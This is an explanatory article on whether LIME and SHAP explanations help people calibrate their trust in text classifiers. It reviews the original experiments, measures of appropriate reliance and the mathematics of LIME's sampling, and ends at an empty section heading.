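# Limits of LIME and SHAP for Calibrating Trust in Text Models

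## What LIME and SHAP are, and why they were expected to guide trust

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both make changed copies of one input, such as a product review, run the model on the copies, and estimate from the results how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Both teams expected that people who could see why a model gave an answer would be better able to decide whether to trust it.

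Researchers still use both methods. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) names them as examples of the explanations people want from models in law and healthcare, and warns that a convincing explanation may be inaccurate. LIME also has many variants, though the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed standard for evaluating them.

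LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP are both local, post-hoc and model-agnostic. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) define all three terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global one describes how the model behaves in general. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. Lundberg and Lee also offered faster versions of SHAP for particular kinds of model.

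### A text classifier and its explanation

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to a category, such as spam or not spam, a polite or rude request, or a favourable or hostile review. Its developers train it on examples labelled with the correct category, and for a new text it returns a probability for each category. Most modern classifiers are black boxes to their users, who can see the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out, but not the calculation in between. That calculation involves too many numbers for anyone to follow, and the model's owner may not disclose them.

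Suppose a classifier receives the review "Dull plot, but the acting is superb" and returns a probability of 0.80 that the review is favourable. An explanation might show the same sentence with "superb" in dark green, "acting" in pale green and "dull" in red. Green marks words that raised the probability, red marks words that lowered it, and a deeper colour means a stronger effect.

Software splits a text into tokens before a classifier processes it. A token may be a whole word or a fragment, so "superb" might enter the model as "super" and "b". An explanation does not have to follow these divisions, because whoever runs it chooses the unit, the piece of text that receives a score. The unit can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole passage. A perturbation is a changed copy of the input, usually with some units removed or replaced. "Dull plot, but the acting is" is a perturbation of the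 review, and if the classifier's probability drops from 0.80 to 0.35 on it, the drop is evidence that "superb" mattered. An attribution score is the number that an explanation method finally assigns to a unit for its influence on the output. The colours are only a way of displaying these scores. Ribeiro and colleagues, in a demonstration of LIME for text published in the same year under the same title, displayed them as a bar chart of the most important words and as highlighting in the text.

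LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input by removing words at random, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original text. The surrogate adds up one number per word, and these numbers are the attribution scores. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits it to a handful of words. The method relies on the idea that a rule too simple to describe the model everywhere may still describe it well for texts very close to the original.

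SHAP is based on a problem in cooperative game theory, which is how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. To score a word, SHAP measures how much the output changes when the word joins each possible group of the other words, then averages the changes. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and a baseline output. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the result for text classification as a score for each token that shows how much it affects the final decision.

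Both methods thus describe an output as a sum of separate contributions, one per unit. This description fits the word "but" in the review poorly, because much of the word's effect comes from changing the weight of "dull plot".

### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

Researchers often call text high-dimensional, and they may mean any of three quantities. The first is the size of the vocabulary. A simple classifier can represent a text as a "bag of words", a list that counts how many times each vocabulary word appears in the text. The list may have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero for a short review. The second is the length of the vectors inside the model. A neural network turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. The third is the number of units in the input, which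 is seven words for the review above, several hundred for a newspaper article, and many thousands for a contract.

LIME and SHAP largely leave a model's vocabulary and embeddings out of their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished the features a model uses from an "interpretable representation", which for text is a record of which words of the input are present and which are missing. The explanation therefore never includes embeddings or words that do not occur in the text.

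Most of the difficulty comes from the number of units. Each can be kept or removed, so every additional unit doubles the number of possible perturbations. The seven-word review has 128, a twenty-word review has just over a million, and a 300-word text has a 91-digit number of them. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the computation needed to calculate their scores in full grows in this way. For anything longer than a sentence or two, both methods must work from a small sample of the possible perturbations, so the scores are estimates.

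Length is also a problem for the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every weight can be inspected. Mumuni and Mumuni similarly observe that a single pixel in an image gives no clue to the model's decision. A single word in a long contract may be nearly as uninformative.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

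Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction, which means relying on one output enough to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor who reads that a patient probably has flu has to decide whether to trust the prediction, while a hospital considering buying the system has to decide whether to trust the model.

They proposed giving the doctor an explanation of the prediction at hand. In their example, LIME shows that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards flu and "no fatigue" counted against it, and the doctor compares these reasons with what she knows about flu. They proposed giving the hospital a set of explained examples chosen by a procedure called SP-LIME. It looks for a few inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the data, with little repetition.

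People usually decide whether to trust a model by its accuracy on held-out data, the labelled examples that its developers kept out of training. Ribeiro and colleagues had good reason to think this insufficient. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relies on this number will do well on held-out records from the same source but fail on new patients. An explanation that lists the number among the features behind a prediction would reveal a fault that held-out accuracy does not show.

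Lundberg and Lee made the link to trust more briefly, writing that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Their two user studies compared SHAP's scores with the way people assign credit. In one, 30 people divided the credit for a sickness score between two symptoms. The score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, and 2 if the patient had both. In the other, 52 people divided a prize among three men. People's divisions agreed more closely with SHAP than with competing methods, which is some evidence that the scores match intuition about very small problems. Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to rely on a model, so the experimental evidence for the link to trust comes mainly from the LIME paper.

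### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues began with simulated users, programs that follow a fixed rule for reading an explanation. Several kinds of classifier sorted 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative.

In a preliminary test, the researchers measured faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. They trained two kinds of simple model to use at most ten features for any review, so they knew which features LIME should find. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

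The researchers then simulated the decision to trust a prediction. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The simulated user could not run the model again, so it discounted any untrustworthy features in the explanation and checked whether the surrogate's answer changed. The researchers scored the user's verdicts with the F1 measure, which penalises both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt and has a maximum of 100. LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. An older method that approximates the whole model at once scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction flips, scored between 45.0 and 58.1.

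The last simulation tested whether explanations help a user choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial features that were weakly linked to the right answer in the training and validation data but unrelated to it in the test data. They collected pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the classifier that depended on them less. With LIME explanations of examples selected by SP-LIME, the user picked the better classifier more often than with the alternatives.

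The best-known study with real people used a classifier that sorted online newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers trained a second classifier on data with many of these accidental cues removed, and it scored lower on the held-out messages, at 88.6%. They then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages from each category. The original scored 57.3%, close to chance, and the second scored 69.0%.

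Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning then judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Choosing by held-out accuracy would have given the wrong answer. The workers saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words for each classifier. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the documents were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's procedure, which made four conditions with 100 people in each. Workers did well in all four and best with LIME and SP-LIME together. The paper shows the results only in a chart, but a blog summary with the same title, *Why should I trust you?* (2016), reports 89% correct for the best condition.

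In a follow-up, crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words for it to ignore. Ten people began, the researchers retrained a classifier for each of them, and two further rounds produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the roughly 200 words removed along each path through the three rounds, at least half of the workers had chosen 174.

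The husky study used photographs. The researchers trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

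### What the tests had in common

These results are encouraging, and the newsgroup figures are hard to dismiss for their purpose. People without training spotted a fault that did not show up in the standard measure of quality. But in every test the fault was a false cue that the researchers had planted or already knew about, and that a lay reader could easily recognise. It takes no expertise to see that "Posting" is a poor reason to label a message atheist, or that snow is a poor reason to label a dog a wolf. The task was even easier for the simulated users, because the researchers specified which features they should distrust.

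Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when users do not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to depend on a planted tag, stripe or background blur, and asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for deployment. Participants who were not warned of the false cue did not detect the model's reliance on it with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Among those who were warned, only one kind helped, and only with visible cues. The study used images and did not test LIME, so it does not overturn the 2016 results, but it does suggest that those results depended on how noticeable the fault was.

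The husky study also had no control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations. Because the same students looked at the same pictures both times, some of the change could have come from the second look or from guessing what the researchers were after. The newsgroup study compared four groups, but all of them saw explanations, so it ranks explanation methods but doesn't show how well people would have done with only the documents and predictions.

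*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the husky task with the missing comparisons. Its 242 participants studied a biased classifier's predictions and then had to predict its answers on new pictures. After the last round of training, people without explanations were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people with the best method, Grad-CAM. Three of the six methods gave a statistically significant advantage. A control group who saw highlighting unrelated to the model did slightly worse than people who saw none. The original finding therefore looks broadly sound, though LIME was again absent and the study measured understanding of the model rather than trust in it. None of the six methods helped when the same team tested a classifier that confused two species of fox, where no background cue revealed how it chose its answers.

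The models in these studies were also simple. The newsgroup classifier worked from word counts, the husky classifier was a basic statistical model applied to features from an image network, and the direct test of faithfulness used models limited to ten features. The theoretical guarantees also apply to simple models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note that LIME provably recovers the weights of a model that adds up its weighted inputs, but they prove negative results for complex models. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be, by a mathematical measure of complexity. By that standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Their proofs concern tabular data, and other definitions of "informative" are possible. Still,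 success on a simple classifier gives little reason to trust these methods on a large language model.

### The argument from explanation to calibrated trust

An example in the LIME paper shows how easily trust in a model can be confused with trust in a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why an image network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They wrote that this kind of explanation enhances trust in the classifier, even though its top prediction is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. This is defensible as a claim about the model, but more trust is the wrong result for someone who has to act on that prediction. That person needs calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is.

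The LIME paper never sets out in full why explanations should produce calibrated trust, but its parts are there. Explanations help people, it holds, if they are "faithful and intelligible", and people can use prior knowledge of a subject to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The scores are faithful to the model.
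2. The reader understands what the scores mean.
3. The reader can judge whether the reasons they show are good ones.
4. Good reasons go with correct outputs, and bad reasons with incorrect ones.

If all four hold, a reader who accepts outputs with good reasons and rejects the rest will mostly accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. If any fails, the reader may become more confident or more suspicious without getting better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

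The 2016 experiments support some of the premises better than others. The evidence for faithfulness is that LIME recovered known features in very simple models. The newsgroup study supports the second and third premises, at least for a handful of words on a familiar subject. It also supports the fourth as a claim about whole models, since the classifier whose explanations made more sense did better on new web pages, though it still got 31% of them wrong.

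No experiment tested the fourth premise for single predictions. The simulated users scored highly by identifying predictions that depended on forbidden features, whether or not those predictions were correct. In the LIME team's guitar example, a wrong answer has a reasonable explanation. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, the team's introduction for a general audience, published by O'Reilly, gives the reverse case. A classifier labelled a newsgroup message correctly because of the word "posting", so a reader who rejected the label for its bad reason would have rejected a correct answer.

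## What it means for trust to be calibrated

To find out whether LIME and SHAP calibrate trust, researchers need a precise definition of calibrated trust and a way to measure it. They take many of their terms from older research on automation, and they still disagree about how to apply those terms to advice from AI.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation for work it is unfit to do, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have helped. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as an exact match between a user's trust and the system's capabilities and performance, with neither misuse nor disuse.

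Trust can match a model's reliability overall or case by case. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a reader feels 80% sure of every answer it gives. The reader's trust is well calibrated overall, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to reject. The doctor in the LIME paper has to act on one diagnosis, so their trust needs to rise and fall with the model's chance of being right in each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) adopt this case-by-case goal in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They stress that it differs from enhancing trust, since persuading people to trust an inferior model deceives them.

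Reliance, unlike trust, is behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that following the advice is their best option, or trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can count both directly, without asking people about their feelings.

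Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Whether anyone can do this depends on the mistakes the model makes. If its errors follow no pattern that a person could notice, the best policy is to accept every answer when the model is more accurate than the person, and none when it is less accurate. For example, someone who is right half the time should then always defer to a system that is right 99% of the time, and will accept all its mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that appropriate reliance lacks a good definition, but reports that a common standard is to agree with correct recommendations and disagree with incorrect ones. By that standard, the person fails whenever they accept a mistake, even though they had no better policy. Explanations can improve on blanket acceptance only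 if the reasons they display tend to differ between correct and incorrect answers, which is the fourth premise of the argument for LIME.

### Warranted trust

Trust can also match a model's reliability by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) therefore ask what caused the trust. In their account, people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as give correct answers or treat two groups equally. The paper calls this expectation a contract. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's real ability would change the trust.

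Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. A well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and a good model, so this user will often trust models that deserve it. But the user would trust the model just as much if it became worse. The coloured words in an explanation could have a similar effect if readers take the display itself as a sign of quality.

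Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, secretly or openly making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. They describe this area of evaluation as underdeveloped.

They also say that for a model's reasoning to produce warranted trust, the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must agree with the user's prior ideas of how the task should be done. These conditions closely follow the first three premises behind LIME. The fourth premise corresponds to a further requirement that the prior ideas be useful for judging whether the model will keep its contract.

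In another example from Jacovi and colleagues, a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, but it is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets the user anticipate where the model is more likely to be right. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

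### More trust with the same accuracy

A hypothetical example shows how far calibration can diverge from the amount of trust and from the combined accuracy of reader and model. A model chooses between two labels in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. A reader accepts or rejects each choice, and rejecting one label means giving the other. The reader goes through the cases once without explanations and once with them, and remembers nothing from the first round.

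| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 37.5 points | 7.5 points |

Without explanations, the reader correctly accepts 70 answers and correctly rejects 10. With them, the reader correctly accepts 78 and correctly rejects 2, so the number of correct decisions is 80 both times. Joint accuracy alone would suggest that the explanations made no difference, while acceptance alone, which rises from 80 answers to 96, would suggest that they built trust.

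But the reader has become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last row shows the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. This gap would be 100 points for a reader who distinguished them perfectly and about zero for one who accepted answers at random. After the explanations are added, it falls from 37.5 points to 7.5. The chance that an accepted answer is right falls from 87.5% to 81%, barely above the model's overall accuracy of 80%.

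Joint accuracy stays level only because the model happens to be right 80% of the time. If the reader's acceptance rates stayed the same but the model were right in only 60 cases out of 100, as it might be on an unfamiliar kind of text, joint accuracy would be 72.5% without explanations and 62.5% with them. If the model were right in 95 cases, joint accuracy would be 85.6% without explanations and 93.1% with them. An experiment that pairs a strong model with weak participants can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even when they only make people accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues interpret an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan this way, because the model there was 87% accurate, the people were 51% accurate, and explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong predictions.

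Better calibration can also leave joint accuracy unchanged. This happened when Zhang and colleagues showed people the model's confidence scores, probably because the people tended to struggle with the same cases as the model.

### The calibration of a model's probabilities

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "calibration" for a property of the model alone, with no reader involved. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the reviews to which it assigns a label with probability 0.80, about 80% should really have that label. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary, researchers sort a model's *N* predictions into *M* bins by stated probability and compute

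$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, accₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confₘ is the average probability the model assigned to them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to 60 predictions and gets 80% of them right, and assigns 0.60 to another 40 and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

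A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities are uninformative. The model in the worked example could achieve an ECE of zero by assigning a probability of 0.80 to all 100 answers, but this would not help a reader decide which 20 to reject. LIME and SHAP explain a model's output without changing its probabilities, so they do not affect its ECE, even if they change how much a reader trusts the model.

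### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Many studies measure trust with questionnaires in which people rate how reliable a system seems or how willing they would be to depend on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. To assess calibration, researchers must also compare the ratings with the model's reliability. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where they already know the answer, measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

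The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement or acceptance rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's. Because this includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway, Zhang and colleagues prefer the switch rate, which is how often the person adopts the model's answer when the two disagree. To measure this, researchers usually have people answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Both rates show only how much people rely on a model, regardless of whether the model was right.

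Over-reliance and under-reliance rates do account for it, but Schemmer and colleagues object that these rates can also credit a person for merely agreeing with the model. Suppose the reader in the worked example had answered alone first and disagreed with the model in 40 cases, 24 where the model was right and 16 where it was wrong. Then 56 of the 70 right answers accepted without explanations were already the reader's own, and the reader gained only 14 from the model.

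Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside every case in which person and model agreed from the start, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

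Without explanations, the reader has an RAIR of 14 out of 24, or 58%, and an RSR of 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. With explanations, and the same initial answers, RAIR rises to 22 out of 24, or 92%, while RSR falls to 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. Reporting the two ratios separately shows this trade-off. Real experiments produce similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

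A combined score can hide the trade-off between following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance, but people only followed correct advice more often and did not override incorrect advice any more often. The paper warns against reading the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

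### An unsettled set of measures

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no consensus on how to measure it. Ten experiments compared people's final decisions with the correctness of the advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used the dominance view, which measures whether the technology's influence over the person was beneficial or detrimental.

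These approaches can label the same event differently. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and follows it, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' terms, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. When the person and the model have the same wrong answer from the start and the person keeps it, this is over-reliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case.

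Studies can also use the same name for different fractions. The over-reliance rates in the worked example divide the wrong answers accepted by all the model's wrong answers. A formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis instead divides the correct initial answers that people abandoned because of the advice by all initial disagreements. Without explanations, the reader abandoned 6 correct answers in 40 disagreements, so the same behaviour gives a rate of 15% instead of 50%. Comparing over-reliance rates from two experiments therefore requires checking what each one divided by.

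It is also unclear how well these measures apply in practice. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and that 7 used simulated AI systems. Most involved answers that were either right or wrong. A summary or letter written by a language model may be partly correct, and a reader may accept some of it and edit the rest, so accept-or-reject rates do not measure reliance on it well. The review states more firmly that high trust or confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

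### The meta-analysis of 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combines the largest body of evidence about explanations and trust, 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. Thirty of the studies used model-agnostic methods such as LIME and SHAP. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was positive and statistically significant, at about 0.20. Atf and Lewis call this moderate in their abstract, but the scale in their paper classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular system.

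Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation. The pooled figure therefore reflects how much people trusted the systems. Atf and Lewis did not separate trust in correct outputs from trust in incorrect ones, or compare people's trust with the models' accuracy. They do distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and advise designers to focus on the latter.

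Without that comparison, neither a positive nor a negative correlation is evidence about calibration. If the reader in the worked example had also reported more trust after seeing the explanations, the result would have strengthened the positive correlation, even though over-reliance had risen to 90%. The husky study would have weakened the correlation because fewer students trusted the classifier after seeing LIME's explanations, even though losing trust was the right response. To show calibration, the 90 studies would have needed to report trust or acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs, or vary the models' reliability and check whether trust changed with it.

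## How LIME samples a text, and why its scores can shift

LIME chooses its perturbed texts at random, so two runs on the same review and the same model can give different scores. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument for LIME, that the scores describe the model. If "superb" is the top word in one run and "plot" in the next, a reader who judges a prediction by its reasons might accept it the first time and reject it the second. How much the scores shift depends on how LIME draws its sample and on the length of the text.

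### From a text to a list of scores

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the procedure in LIME's own software as of October 2020. With the default settings, it has seven steps:

1. List the *d* distinct words in the text. "Dull plot, but the acting is superb" has seven.
2. Draw a number *s* from 1 to *d*, with every number equally likely.
3. Pick *s* of the words at random and delete every occurrence of each. With *s* = 3, the result might be "Dull, but acting is".
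4. Run the model on the shortened text and record its probability for the category in question.
5. Give the shortened text a weight, which is higher the fewer words it has lost.
6. Repeat until there are 5,000 shortened texts, and fit a linear surrogate to the recorded probabilities.
7. Show the reader the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

Because LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, each word gets a single score for the whole text. If a review contains both "good acting" and "not a good plot", the two uses of "good" share one score.

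The surrogate is a weighted least-squares fit. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

Here *n* is the number of shortened texts, *y*ᵢ is the model's output on text *i*, and πᵢ is that text's weight. The value *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if text *i* still contains word *j* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution score of word *j*. The last term pulls the coefficients towards zero, but it makes almost no difference with 5,000 samples, a few dozen distinct words and the default λ of 1.

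The last step can include selecting words as well as sorting the coefficients. In *Why should I trust you?*, Ribeiro and colleagues first used the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to select a fixed number of words, then refitted the scores using only those words. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection out of their analysis, so their results apply to the full set of scores, not the short list that a reader usually sees.

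### How local the sample is

Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of" the input. The weights determine what counts as the vicinity. LIME represents the original text as a row of *d* ones and a shortened text as the same row with zeros for the missing words. It then computes the cosine distance between the rows, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If a fraction *t* of the distinct words is missing, the cosine is √(1−*t*), and the weight is

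$$\pi(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls as LIME removes more words. Its default is 0.25, which appears in the software as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100.

| Share of distinct words missing | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with ν = 0.25 (default) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
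| Weight with ν = 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

For a text with 200 distinct words, LIME's default settings define "local" very broadly. The average sample is missing about 100 words, and a sample missing that many still gets a weight of about 0.50. Just over half of the total weight goes to samples missing more than a quarter of their words. Only about 25 of the 5,000 samples delete exactly one word, chosen at random, so LIME never deletes about 88% of the words on their own. It has to estimate each word's effect from samples that are also missing many others.

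Deleting words in groups makes every sample carry information about every word and lets the surrogate detect words that can substitute for each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either one alone may leave the probability unchanged, even though the model relies on the pair. But the scores then partly describe how the model treats badly damaged texts, on which it may behave oddly.

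The weight also depends only on how many words are missing, so a review missing only "not" is treated as being as close to the original as one missing only "the".

### What the scores settle towards

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that as the number of samples grows, the scores settle towards fixed values for any model whose outputs are bounded, as probabilities are. If the bandwidth is large and the text has many distinct words, the value for word *j* is approximately

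$$\beta_j\approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f\mid \text{word } j \text{ present}\right]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left[f\mid \text{word } k \text{ present}\right]\right)$$

where *f* is the model's output on a randomly shortened text. A word therefore gets a high score if the model's average output on texts that keep the word is well above the typical average for texts that keep some other word.

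These limiting scores are linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this with two random forests, apart from some sampling noise. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME scores are the averages of the individual trees' scores. This holds even if a tree's output is not a sum of separate contributions from each word.

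They also checked whether the scores make sense for models simple enough to understand directly. The first was a linear model based on TF-IDF, which represents each word by how often it occurs in the text, adjusted upwards if it is rare in other texts. LIME's score for each word was about 1.36 times the word's true contribution, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and words the model ignored scored close to zero. The derivation assumes a large bandwidth, but its result matched 100 runs of LIME with the default settings on a restaurant review with 29 distinct words.

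The second kind was a small decision tree. One tree returned 1 if a review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. LIME gave clearly positive scores to these three words and scores near zero to the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau reasonably count this as a success, since LIME identified exactly the words that the model uses.

The same tree shows how the broad sample changes what a score means. In a review that contains all three words, deleting "about" never changes the output as long as "food" remains. Yet for a long review at the default bandwidth, their formulas imply a score of roughly 0.2 for "about" and roughly 0.6 for "food". The score for "about" comes entirely from shortened texts that have lost "food". It is correct by LIME's definition, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that deleting only "about" from this review would lower the output.

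Changing the bandwidth changes the values that the scores settle towards. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. At 0.1, texts that have lost half their words get almost no weight, while at the default they get half the weight of an intact text. The two scores therefore measure different things about the model, and a reader cannot tell from a display of coloured words which one is shown. Such reversals do not always occur. For the decision tree, the main words stayed in the same order at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. But Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Taking more samples would not help, because it only brings the scores closer to the values for the chosen bandwidth.

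### A sample-size condition that is too loose to use

The proof that the scores settle comes with a condition on the number of samples. Leaving out constants, the scores will be within a distance ε of their limit with probability at least 1−η if

$$n\gtrsim \max\left\{M^2 d^{9}e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^{5}e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where *M* is a bound on the size of the model's output. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, *M* can be 1. The first term in the braces is then the larger one, and doubling the number of distinct words multiplies it by 512. At the default bandwidth, the exponential factor alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a text with 200 distinct words, the condition asks for more than 10⁹⁰ samples, and LIME takes 5,000.

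The condition guarantees stable scores when it holds, but scores can also be stable when it doesn't, so it doesn't show that 5,000 samples are too few. It is also extremely loose, since it requires more than 10⁸² samples for the 29-word review on which 5,000 samples agreed closely with the theory. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the true dependence on *d* is milder than their proof shows, and they saw no loss of accuracy when they moved to a text with 52 distinct words. With only 50 samples, the scores varied wildly between runs. Experiments are needed to find out whether 5,000 samples are enough for a longer text and a more complex model.

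### Repeated runs on the same text

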